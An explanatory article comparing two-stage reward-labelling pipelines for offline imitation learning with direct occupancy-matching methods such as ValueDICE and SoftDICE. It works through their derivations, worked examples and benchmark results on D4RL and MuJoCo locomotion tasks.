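# Learning a reward from demonstrations compared with direct imitation methods such as ValueDICE and DemoDICE

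## Learning from demonstrations when no reward is given

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores each step the agent takes. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward, and demonstrating the task is often easier. In offline imitation learning, the agent also cannot practise the task and must learn from a fixed set of recordings alone.

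Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) set up a typical case in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. A simulated Jaco robot arm has to perform an insertion inside a basket 20 centimetres square, with 64-by-64-pixel images as its only view of the scene. The researchers had 8,000 recorded episodes of 400 steps each. They chose each successful episode as an expert demonstration with a probability of one in sixteen, which gave them 189 demonstrations. They left the other 7,811 episodes unlabelled and discarded the true rewards. The unlabelled data is worth using because it still contains most of the successful episodes.

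There are two ways to learn a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, from this data. A two-stage pipeline trains or computes a reward from the 189 demonstrations, labels every step of all 8,000 episodes with it, and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. A direct imitation method uses no reward labels and trains the policy on a single objective, reducing the distance between its behaviour and the expert's. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduced ValueDICE, which does this using the expert's transitions. The later DemoDICE also uses the unlabelled data.

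Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, use two stages. They first label each episode with rewards based on how closely it aligns with a demonstration, then train a policy on the labelled episodes with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. They argue that separating the stages makes the method more modular, though it means choosing the offline algorithm separately, and that the method is more robust than the alternatives on the benchmarks they tried.

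Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, that learning a reward from behaviour generally does not identify a unique reward, while imitation reproduces a policy or the pattern of states and actions that goes with it. A learned reward can therefore lead to a good policy without being the reward the expert had in mind.

### Policies and occupancies

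Reward learning and direct imitation both work in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In imitation learning, the reward exists in principle, but the learner never observes it. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of $\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ over all time steps $t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from following $\pi$ starting in state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

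The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\bigl[P^\pi_0(s,a)+\gamma P^\pi_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 P^\pi_2(s,a)+\cdots\bigr].$$

Here $P^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the chance that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Some papers leave it out, which changes only the scale. Occupancy matters because the return is a weighted sum of rewards, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If a learner reproduces the expert's occupancy, it earns the expert's return under any reward, even one that was never specified.

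In a fixed environment a policy and its occupancy determine each other. One direction is plain: run the policy and count. For the other, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an older theorem by Syed and colleagues which recovers the policy by division:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

If an agent spends 3% of its discounted time in some state turning left and 1% in the same state turning right, then it turns left there three times in four. (In a state the agent never reaches, the division is zero by zero and the occupancy leaves the action open.) Not every table of shares is a possible occupancy, though. The time spent in a state has to equal the time that flows into it:

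$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} p(s|s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Tran and colleagues compare this to the conservation of traffic in a road network.

With real data, the expert's occupancy is known only from a finite sample. Ho and Ermon point out that matching this sample exactly would keep the learner from every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, and in a large environment nearly all pairs are missing. Practical methods therefore have to generalise from the sample, and they do so in different ways.

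### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method ignores occupancy. Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem and maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_k|s_k)$$

over the $N$ recorded pairs. It needs no reward and no interaction with the environment.

The weakness of behavioural cloning is compounding error. Suppose the cloned policy moves the robot's gripper a few millimetres off the expert's path. The next image is slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the policy's next action is a little worse, which takes the gripper further off. The expert never strayed, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. The cloning loss doesn't penalise this drift, because it scores the policy's actions only at states the expert visited.

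Behavioral cloning (BC) does better with more demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it reached satisfactory performance on four simulated walking and running tasks when given enough data, and it needed fewer demonstrations than their own method on a simple reaching task. But on a simulated humanoid, it never passed 60% of the expert's performance.

Cloning the unlabelled data as well as the demonstrations can help or hurt, depending on the quality of that data. Żołna and colleagues tried it on their robot tasks, where the score is the number of steps out of 400 with the task solved. Compared with cloning the demonstrations alone, cloning everything lowered the score from 181 to 103 for sliding a block but raised it from 129 to 210 for stacking a toy banana. BC has no way to distinguish the recorded actions worth copying from the rest, and both routes are largely meant to provide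 one.

### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning does have such a means, provided somebody supplies the rewards. It learns a policy from a fixed set of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ with no new data collection. The standard recipe is to train a network $Q$ so that its value for each recorded pair agrees with the target

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The trouble is the maximum, which runs over all actions, including those that nobody took in state $s'$.

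Suppose a state offers ten actions, each truly worth 5, and the dataset contains only one of them. The network has to estimate the other nine. Some estimates will be too low and others too high, and the maximum selects the highest, perhaps 8. That 8 is then used in the target for the preceding state, where another maximum can add more error. An agent that could act would try the overestimated action, get 5 and correct its estimate. Offline training doesn't allow this correction, and *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that values far from the recorded actions can be arbitrarily wrong. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that standard algorithms can diverge even on expert trajectories, since such data is narrow and leaves most actions untried.

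Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm that Luo and colleagues run on their labels, avoids this problem by never evaluating actions outside the dataset. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) build it from three parts in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. First, a state-value network estimates what the better recorded actions in a state are worth, using an asymmetric loss. At the common setting of 0.7, the squared error is multiplied by 0.7 when the estimate is below a recorded action's value and by 0.3 when it is above, so the estimate settles above the average. A second network then estimates each action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed. Finally, the policy is trained by weighted behavioural cloning, which gives a recorded action more weight the further its value exceeds the estimate for its state.

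IQL can thus combine good parts of different episodes, but only by using recorded actions. It still depends on coverage, the condition that the dataset contains the state-action pairs the target policy would visit.

### The common ancestor

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) attacks compounding error by matching occupancies instead of single decisions. Its central part is a discriminator, a classifier $h(s,a)$ that tries to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. (Ho and Ermon have their classifier score high on the learner's pairs and treat its logarithm as a cost. The version here, with high scores for the expert, follows the ValueDICE paper.) A classifier trained to its optimum satisfies

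$$\log h(s,a)-\log\bigl(1-h(s,a)\bigr)=\log\frac{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the expert's occupancy. The fraction on the right is the density ratio, which is how much more often the expert's occupancy contains the pair than the learner's does. If the expert visits a pair four times as often, $h$ equals 0.8 and the log ratio is $\log 4$, about 1.39.

That number can serve as a reward. It is positive where the expert goes more than the learner and negative where the learner goes too much, and a policy that maximises its discounted sum minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $d^\pi$ to $d^{\mathrm{exp}}$, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. (Ho and Ermon's own cost leads to a close relative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

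GAIL then repeats three steps. The current policy acts in the environment to produce new trajectories, the discriminator takes a training step on those trajectories and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step on the resulting reward. In this form, GAIL has to alternate between discriminator and policy updates because $d^\pi$ is in the denominator of the ratio and changes whenever the policy does.

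On the larger simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size that Ho and Ermon tested. However, it needed about as many environment samples as training the expert on the true reward had. When Żołna and colleagues removed interaction with the environment by applying an off-policy variant of GAIL to their fixed datasets, the returns were close to zero.

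Each family avoids fresh interaction in a different way. ValueDICE rewrites the divergence so that it can be estimated without samples from $d^\pi$, which also removes the separate reinforcement learning step. The two-stage pipelines keep a reward and a reinforcement learner, but they compute the reward once, using fixed data, and never revise it as the policy changes.

### Modularity and robustness

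From here on, a method is modular if one of its parts can be replaced without re-deriving or retuning the other. GAIL's reward and reinforcement learner are separate pieces of code, and the learner could be swapped, but GAIL isn't modular because its reward is only right for the current policy and has to train alongside it. Luo and colleagues finish labelling the dataset with rewards before any policy training starts, so it can be used with any offline algorithm that accepts rewards, without re-deriving anything.

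It is less clear whether changing the labelling method means retuning the offline algorithm. Luo and colleagues squash and rescale their rewards, noting that many offline algorithms can be sensitive to reward scale. For example, in the ablations of *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), IQL's total return dropped by 17.2% without reward normalisation. A new labelling method changes the range and spread of the rewards, so the offline algorithm may well need new settings. Only an experiment that swaps the components can show how much retuning is needed.

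The price that Luo and colleagues concede may also be larger than it sounds. Somebody with no reward and no simulator has no easy way to find out which offline algorithm works best on their data. (Direct methods have settings to tune too, and face the same blindness.)

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions get worse, which can happen in at least four ways. The unlabelled data may be poor, with more failures and fewer near-expert episodes. The demonstrations may be few, such as one instead of ten. The trajectories may be missing steps or whole stretches, which could hurt some methods differently from others, since ValueDICE trains on linked triples of state, action and next state, whereas optimal transport labelling aligns entire episodes. Finally, the environment may change between the recordings and the test, for instance through different friction or a heavier limb.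 This weakens the theory a little, because *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states the one-to-one link between policy and occupancy for a single environment, and under new dynamics the expert's old policy would produce a different occupancy.

Robustness in one of these ways is not evidence of robustness in another. Luo and colleagues base their robustness claim on steady scores across datasets of different composition and on a comparison of one demonstration with ten. The claim therefore covers poor data and few demonstrations, but it doesn't cover broken trajectories or changed environments.

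### The D4RL benchmark

Those datasets come from D4RL, a collection of tasks and recordings that Fu and colleagues assembled for offline reinforcement learning. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a flat running "half-cheetah". Each must move forward as fast as possible without falling, for at most 1,000 steps. Three kinds of dataset matter most for imitation.

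The medium datasets hold one million steps from a single policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early. The medium-replay datasets hold all the steps collected while training such a policy to the medium level, so they are more varied and on average worse. They are also much smaller, with about 201,000 steps for the hopper and 101,000 for each of the other two in the original release. The medium-expert datasets hold two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy. Most of the algorithms that Fu and colleagues ran did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, despite its million expert steps.

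To make tasks comparable, D4RL converts returns into a normalised score:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and a score of 100 is that of an expert. For locomotion, the expert is an agent trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic. Scores can exceed 100. Papers often add up the scores on the nine locomotion datasets, so expert-level performance on all of them gives a total of 900.

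"Medium" covers a wide range of scores on this scale. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the medium policy at roughly a third of expert performance, but in Luo and colleagues' results, plain cloning of the medium data scores 42.6 on the half-cheetah, 52.9 on the hopper and 75.3 on the walker. A method that scores 75 on the walker's medium data may therefore have only copied the data.

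## ValueDICE: matching the expert without an explicit reward

ValueDICE removes GAIL's need for fresh trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues algebraically rewrite the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's occupancy and the expert's so that no term requires the learner's own data. This also eliminates the separate reward, which makes ValueDICE a clean test of what an agent gains or loses by learning without one.

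### Rewriting the divergence

The quantity to minimise is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{exp}})=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)}.$$

Nobody has a formula for either occupancy, so nobody can compute the ratio directly. The first step replaces it with a search over functions. By a theorem of Donsker and Varadhan,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{exp}})=\min_{x}\;\log\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathrm{exp}}}\!\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[x(s,a)\right],$$

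where $x$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. The minimum falls at $x^*=\log(d^\pi/d^{\mathrm{exp}})$, give or take a constant.

Suppose there are only two pairs, and the expert splits its time 80% to 20% between them while the learner splits its time evenly. The best $x$ is then $\log(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$ on the first pair and $\log(0.5/0.2)=0.92$ on the second. The first term is $\log(0.8\times 0.625+0.2\times 2.5)=\log 1=0$ and the second is 0.223. Subtracting the second from the first gives $-0.223$, which is minus the divergence. No other choice of $x$ gives a lower total. For example, halving both values gives $-0.164$. In practice, a neural network represents $x$ and is trained by gradient descent.

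So far this is no improvement on GAIL, since the second expectation still runs over pairs that the learner visits. The second step is a change of variables borrowed from DualDICE, an earlier method for estimating density ratios from fixed data. Write $x$ in terms of another function $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu):

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu(s,a),\qquad \mathcal{B}^\pi\nu(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,\nu(s',a').$$

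$x$ is the value of $\nu$ now minus its discounted value one step later. For this step of the derivation, Kostrikov and colleagues require the log ratio to stay within fixed bounds everywhere. A learner that visits a state-action pair the expert never visits violates this condition, because the ratio there is infinite.

The change of variables pays off in the second expectation. Written out over time, it is

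$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\nu(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

Each step subtracts $\gamma^{t+1}\nu(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, and the next step adds it back. Everything cancels except the very first term, which leaves $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$.

A small example shows the cancellation. If $\gamma=0.5$ and $\nu$ along a trajectory is 4, then 2, then 0 at every later step, the differences are $4-0.5\times 2=3$, then $2-0.5\times 0=2$, then zeros. Weighted by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, they add up to $3+0.5\times 2=4$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives 2. The short form gives the same value, $0.5\times 4=2$.

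Putting the pieces together, and letting the policy maximise what $\nu$ minimises, gives the ValueDICE objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\;\log\Bigl(\sum_{s,a}d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)\,e^{\nu(s,a)-\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu(s,a)}\Bigr)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{s,a}p_0(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\nu(s,a).$$

The first term needs expert transitions $(s,a,s')$, and the second needs starting states. Both terms also use the current policy's actions in given states, but the computer can get these directly from the policy network, so the learner never has to act in the environment to train on this objective.

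### Where the reward went

The best $\nu$ satisfies $\nu^*-\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu^*=x^*$. Moving one term across gives

$$\nu^*(s,a)=\log\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu^*(s',a')\right],$$

which has exactly the form of the equation for a Q-function. The log ratio sits where the reward would be, and the discounted value of the next pair follows. The sign is flipped, so $\nu^*$ adds up future costs, and $-\nu^*$ is the Q-function for the reward $\log(d^{\mathrm{exp}}/d^\pi)$. That is the same reward that GAIL's discriminator produces in the version described earlier. The policy update shifts probability towards actions with low total cost. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore argue that their policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning in disguise. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*,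 read the algorithm the same way: ValueDICE learns the Q-function of the adversarial reward directly and skips the reward.

ValueDICE needs one fewer network than an actor-critic version of GAIL, which trains a discriminator to supply rewards, a critic to estimate their sum over time, and a policy to act on the critic's estimates. In ValueDICE, one function replaces both the discriminator and the critic. There is also no offline algorithm to choose.

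ValueDICE leaves users without a reward to inspect, reuse or replace. They could recover one from a trained $\nu$ by subtracting the discounted next value, but Arenz and Neumann point out that an adversarial reward is specific to the current policy and flattens out as the learner approaches the expert. When the two occupancies match, their ratio is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0, so a new agent trained on the recovered reward would have nothing to learn from. The method itself, not just its code, therefore lacks modularity, and someone who wants a different policy learner has to go back to the objective.

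Merging the parts doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The policy and $\nu$ optimise the same objective in opposite directions, and a policy that changes too much in one update makes the current $\nu$ out of date. Arenz and Neumann searched over settings for the half-cheetah and found that ValueDICE worked best with five updates of $\nu$ per policy update and a policy learning rate a hundred times smaller than that of $\nu$. Their alternative, O-NAIL, penalises departures from the previous policy, which makes large updates safe in theory. It ran a thousand value updates and ten thousand policy updates in each round.

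O-NAIL appeared to clearly outperform ValueDICE on four simulated tasks when neither method could interact with the environment, but Arenz and Neumann warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. They ran both methods without regularisation, which ValueDICE may need, and started both from a cloned policy. When started from a random policy, O-NAIL failed to learn at all with their chosen settings, while ValueDICE did about as well as before.

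### Sampling bias and the replay buffer

The objective above assumes exact averages, but training estimates them from batches of a few hundred transitions. Because the objective takes the logarithm of an average, the errors don't cancel out over many batches as they would for a plain average. Suppose $e^{x}$ equals 1 on half of the expert's pairs and 3 on the other half. The logarithm of the true average is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Batches of a single pair give $\log 1$ half the time and $\log 3$ the other half, which averages about 0.55. Larger batches reduce this gap but don't eliminate it, and the gradients are biased for the same reason. Kostrikov and colleagues tried smoothing the estimates over successive batches, saw a negligible effect and kept the biased gradients.

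The exponential contains a second average, over the possible next states, but the dataset records only one next state for each action. If $\nu$ is 1 at the current step and the action is equally likely to lead to a state where $\nu$ is 0 or one where it is 2, the exact exponent (ignoring the discount) is $1-1=0$ and the exponential is 1. Using one observed next state at a time gives $e^{1}$ or $e^{-1}$, which average 1.54. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) finds that the ValueDICE objective is therefore unbiased only in environments with deterministic transitions, where each action has a single possible outcome. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of this bias and report that the single-sample estimate was good enough on their benchmarks.

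Kostrikov and colleagues made two further changes for practical use. The first was to treat every state in a trajectory as if an episode had started there. They did this because the occupancy discounts later steps, so the end of a long trajectory hardly counts in the objective. They justify the change by noting that an expert is still an expert wherever it starts. An important side effect is that, when ValueDICE trains offline, both terms of its objective now involve only states that the expert visited.

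The second change applies when the agent is allowed to practise. A handful of demonstrations gives no information about states off the expert's path, so Kostrikov and colleagues mix in transitions from a replay buffer, a store of everything the agent has experienced during training. With a mixing weight $\alpha$ and the buffer's distribution $d^{\mathrm{RB}}$, the method then minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl((1-\alpha)d^\pi+\alpha d^{\mathrm{RB}}\,\big\|\,(1-\alpha)d^{\mathrm{exp}}+\alpha d^{\mathrm{RB}}\bigr),$$

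with $\alpha=0.1$ in practice. The buffer appears on both sides, so the divergence still reaches zero only when the policy's occupancy equals the expert's.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that the mixed divergence is only a lower bound on the original one, and that minimising it doesn't guarantee recovering the expert. Both sides have a point. Subtracting the shared buffer term shows that a mixed divergence of exactly zero forces the two occupancies to be equal, as Kostrikov's team claims. But training never reaches exactly zero, and a small mixed divergence is compatible with a large original one. If the learner spends a little time on a pair that the expert never visits, the original divergence is infinite, while the mixed one can stay small as long as the buffer contains that pair. (This also means that mixing relaxes the awkward condition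 on the change of variables.)

### The original experiments

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested ValueDICE in a toy environment where the states form a ring and the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise. The demonstrations covered only three neighbouring states, numbered 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE learned a policy that goes to states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternates between them. BC cannot learn such a policy from the same demonstrations because they contain no actions from the other states. In a second version with a randomly acting expert, the researchers could compute the true divergence and confirmed that it fell during training.

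The main tests used walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, the standard physics simulator for this kind of work, with the demonstrations from Ho and Ermon's GAIL experiments. The primary baseline was discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), then the most sample-efficient adversarial method. DAC keeps GAIL's explicit reward and separate reinforcement learner, but it needs less interaction with the environment because it trains the discriminator on the whole replay buffer instead of on fresh samples from the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues criticise this because the discriminator then compares the expert with the buffer, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will match the expert.

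With one demonstration trajectory, ValueDICE roughly matched or outperformed DAC on every task except the walker, where its final policy was slightly worse. BC usually failed to recover the expert policy. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE learned faster than DAC on all tasks, but BC matched the expert too, without interacting with the environment. GAIL made no progress within the same number of environment steps. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

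The most relevant comparison for offline learning is in the paper's appendix. ValueDICE outperformed BC when each method had one trajectory and no interaction with the environment. Both policies had the same regularisation. At face value, this is good evidence that matching occupancies extracts more from a demonstration than copying its actions does.

### Cloning with better regularisation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, found that result suspicious, because it seemed to clash with a theorem. Earlier work by Rajaraman and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues had established a lower bound for offline imitation. Take any algorithm that sees only $m$ state-action pairs sampled from the expert's occupancy. However clever it is, there's some environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, and some expert, for which its return is likely to fall short of the expert's by at least

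$$\min\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,m}\right),$$

up to a constant factor, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. A hundred thousand expert pairs leave the bound at 100, and a million bring it down to 10. BC achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no offline method that sees only expert data can do substantially better in the worst case.

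The theorem doesn't by itself contradict the appendix experiment. As Li and colleagues say, a method could equal BC in the worst environment and beat it in all the ones people care about. They also argue that locomotion resembles the worst case, because a fall ends all further reward, like a wrong step off the cliff in the theoretical example. That analogy isn't strong, given their later remarks about how easy these tasks are. Still, the theorem gave them a reason to look more closely at the experiment.

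"Rethinking ValueDICE" reproduced the result that ValueDICE beats behavioural cloning (BC) with one trajectory and no interaction. However, BC did well early in training and got worse as training continued. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network memorises a small dataset and behaves poorly in situations between the examples. Adding even a small amount of weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, brought BC level with ValueDICE, and both came close to the expert.

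ValueDICE's code already included a similar aid, orthogonal regularisation, which is a penalty on the policy network's weights that comes from work on generative models. ValueDICE performed poorly when Li and colleagues switched it off.

The 2019 baseline had the same penalty and still lost, probably because of the form of its policy. Kostrikov and colleagues had BC learn both an average action and a spread around it through shared layers of one network. Li and colleagues observed that this arrangement badly hurts BC, and their own version outputs a single action and trains on squared error. The weak 2019 baseline and the strong 2022 one therefore differ in policy form and weight decay, neither of which involves matching occupancies. The later comparison with and without weight decay does not test the effect of policy form.

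### Why the two methods converge offline

There is also a theoretical reason for the two methods to behave alike. Offline, ValueDICE's objective uses only states from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot offer the main benefit of occupancy matching, guidance on what to do after leaving the expert's path.

They make this precise for the special case $\gamma=0$, with a finite number of states and an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. The next state then drops out of the objective. Written with averages over the $T$ expert steps, what remains is

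$$\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{\nu(s_t,a_t)}\right)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\left[\nu(s_t,a)\right].$$

If the policy gives some probability to an action that the expert didn't take, that action's $\nu$ appears only in the second term, so the minimisation can raise it without limit and drive the objective to minus infinity. When the policy always takes the recorded action, both terms contain the same numbers. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so in that case the objective can't fall below zero. No policy can score above zero, because setting $\nu=0$ everywhere gives zero for every policy. The cloning solution is therefore optimal for ValueDICE.

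ValueDICE normally runs with $\gamma=0.99$, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not extend the proof to this setting, so the claim there rests on the experiments. They prove a stronger result for a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancies. The cloning solution is that method's only optimum when there is one expert trajectory, the horizon is finite and the policy is required to act randomly in unvisited states.

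ValueDICE with $\gamma=0$ also outperformed unregularised BC offline. At $\gamma=0$ an algorithm ignores all consequences of its actions, so its advantage over BC on these tasks can't have come from accounting for the states the policy would reach.

### Easy environments

BC does surprisingly well with a single trajectory despite the problem of compounding error, which Li and colleagues attribute to the benchmark. MuJoCo's locomotion tasks have almost deterministic transitions, and each episode starts from nearly the same position. An agent that copies the expert's actions from the expert's starting point therefore retraces the recorded trajectory and never reaches an unfamiliar state. In theory, BC's shortfall then grows in proportion to the length of the episode, whereas in random environments it can grow with the square of the length. For an episode of 1,000 steps, these growth rates differ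 by up to a factor of 1,000.

The same property protects ValueDICE from the next-state bias described above. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that either method would work on a slippery floor or with an unpredictable object. This caution also applies to other comparisons in this field that use D4RL's hopper, walker and half-cheetah, since those are MuJoCo tasks too.

Robot manipulation might be a harder test. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) includes ValueDICE as one of its baselines on Robomimic, a set of manipulation tasks, to represent imitation methods other than cloning. But the paper is about how best to pretrain a policy that reinforcement learning will later improve, which is a different goal from reproducing the expert, so it doesn't settle the dispute over how ValueDICE compares with well-regularised BC.

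### Demonstrations with missing steps

The lower bound applies only to algorithms that learn from expert data alone. An agent that also learns what happens off the expert's path can in principle do better than BC, and Li and colleagues cite theory that supports this. DemoDICE gets this information from a fixed set of imperfect demonstrations, and the online version of ValueDICE gets it from the replay buffer. Occupancy matching should therefore show an advantage over BC in the online setting.

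Li and colleagues compared ValueDICE's learning curves with and without environment interaction. With one complete trajectory, the interaction made no real difference. They took this as further evidence that ValueDICE succeeds on complete trajectories by doing the same thing as behavioral cloning (BC).

They then made cloning harder by giving each method ten expert trajectories but keeping only one step in every 20, which reduces a full episode of 1,000 steps to 50 transitions. An agent can no longer succeed by copying the recorded trajectory, because most of it is missing. Ho and Ermon had subsampled their demonstrations similarly, which partly explains why BC looks so much weaker in the older literature. Both ValueDICE and DAC could interact with the environment during training.

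On this test, ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked, even though DAC has the weaker theoretical guarantee. DAC keeps an explicit reward and a separate learner, so the result shows that merging the reward into the critic, as ValueDICE does, can have drawbacks beyond the loss of a reusable reward. It isn't evidence for offline two-stage pipelines, since DAC retrains its reward throughout and depends on interaction.

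Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. When a method trains a value estimate to agree with its own estimate for the next state, the target shifts as the estimate changes, and with neural networks this can make training diverge. The standard remedy, which DAC uses but ValueDICE doesn't, is a target network, a second copy of the value network that changes slowly and supplies the next-state values. They suggest that the instability didn't appear on complete trajectories because ValueDICE was effectively doing behavioural cloning, which doesn't train on its own estimates.

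This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the target network, because DAC and ValueDICE also differ in their rewards, their learners and their use of the buffer. A clean test would add a target network to ValueDICE or remove DAC's.

Another candidate is a gap in the recorded data. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) shows for related DICE methods that when a recording lacks the state that follows a given step, that state's value appears in only one term of the objective, so training can push it in one direction without limit. Thinned-out demonstrations have this kind of gap. In ValueDICE, the equivalent problem would arise at a next state whose own action nobody recorded. A target network might slow the drift there without removing its cause.

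ValueDICE's derivation requires the gradient to flow through both $\nu(s,a)$ and $\nu(s',a')$, but a target network blocks the second path. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines what happens when related methods ignore the next-state gradient entirely. In those methods, $\nu$ also enforces the flow condition that makes a table of shares a possible occupancy, and without the next-state gradient it no longer does so. Those are reward-based methods for offline reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that stabilising ValueDICE with a target network could change what the method estimates.

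Other methods keep the single objective and try to strengthen it. SparseDICE, which *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) lists among ValueDICE's successors, adds several regularisers so that it can handle subsampled trajectories.

### SoftDICE's repairs

SoftDICE goes after the flaws in the derivation. Its first change is to the measure of distance. Sun and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other when they are thought of as piles of earth. In its dual form it is

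$$\max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathrm{exp}}}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)],$$

where the constraint keeps $f$ from changing faster than its inputs do. There are no logarithms or exponentials around the averages, so small batches no longer bias the gradients.

The second repair is for episodes that end, as when a hopper falls over. The telescoping sum assumes that an episode never ends. If it stops at step $T$, the cancellation leaves a term of size $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T\nu(s_T,a_T)$. If the earlier example with values 4, 2 and 1 stops at the third value, the long form gives $0.5\times(3+0.5\times 1.5)=1.875$, while the short form still gives 2. The difference of 0.125 is the leftover term. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is negligible after 1,000 steps but still about 0.6 after 50, so early falls matter most. ValueDICE marks the end of an episode with a special state,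 which Sun and colleagues consider insufficient because $\nu$ can be non-zero there. SoftDICE sets the next-state value to zero when an episode ends.

Third, SoftDICE adds an entropy term, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied in the expert's states. This term makes up for scarce demonstrations, as the replay buffer does in ValueDICE, and lets SoftDICE train entirely offline.

With one trajectory and no interaction, SoftDICE reached expert level within 50,000 updates on the hopper, the half-cheetah and a four-legged body called the ant. ValueDICE's performance on the ant and the half-cheetah dropped markedly as training went on. Neither method reached expert level on the walker with one trajectory, but SoftDICE did with more.

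In Sun and colleagues' ablation on the ant, SoftDICE without the entropy term declined in much the same way as ValueDICE, even though its gradients don't have ValueDICE's bias. This counts against their suggestion that biased gradients may explain ValueDICE's decline. Adding an entropy term to ValueDICE didn't fix the problem either. On this task, neither unbiased gradients nor the entropy term was enough alone, and regularisation again accounted for a good part of the result.

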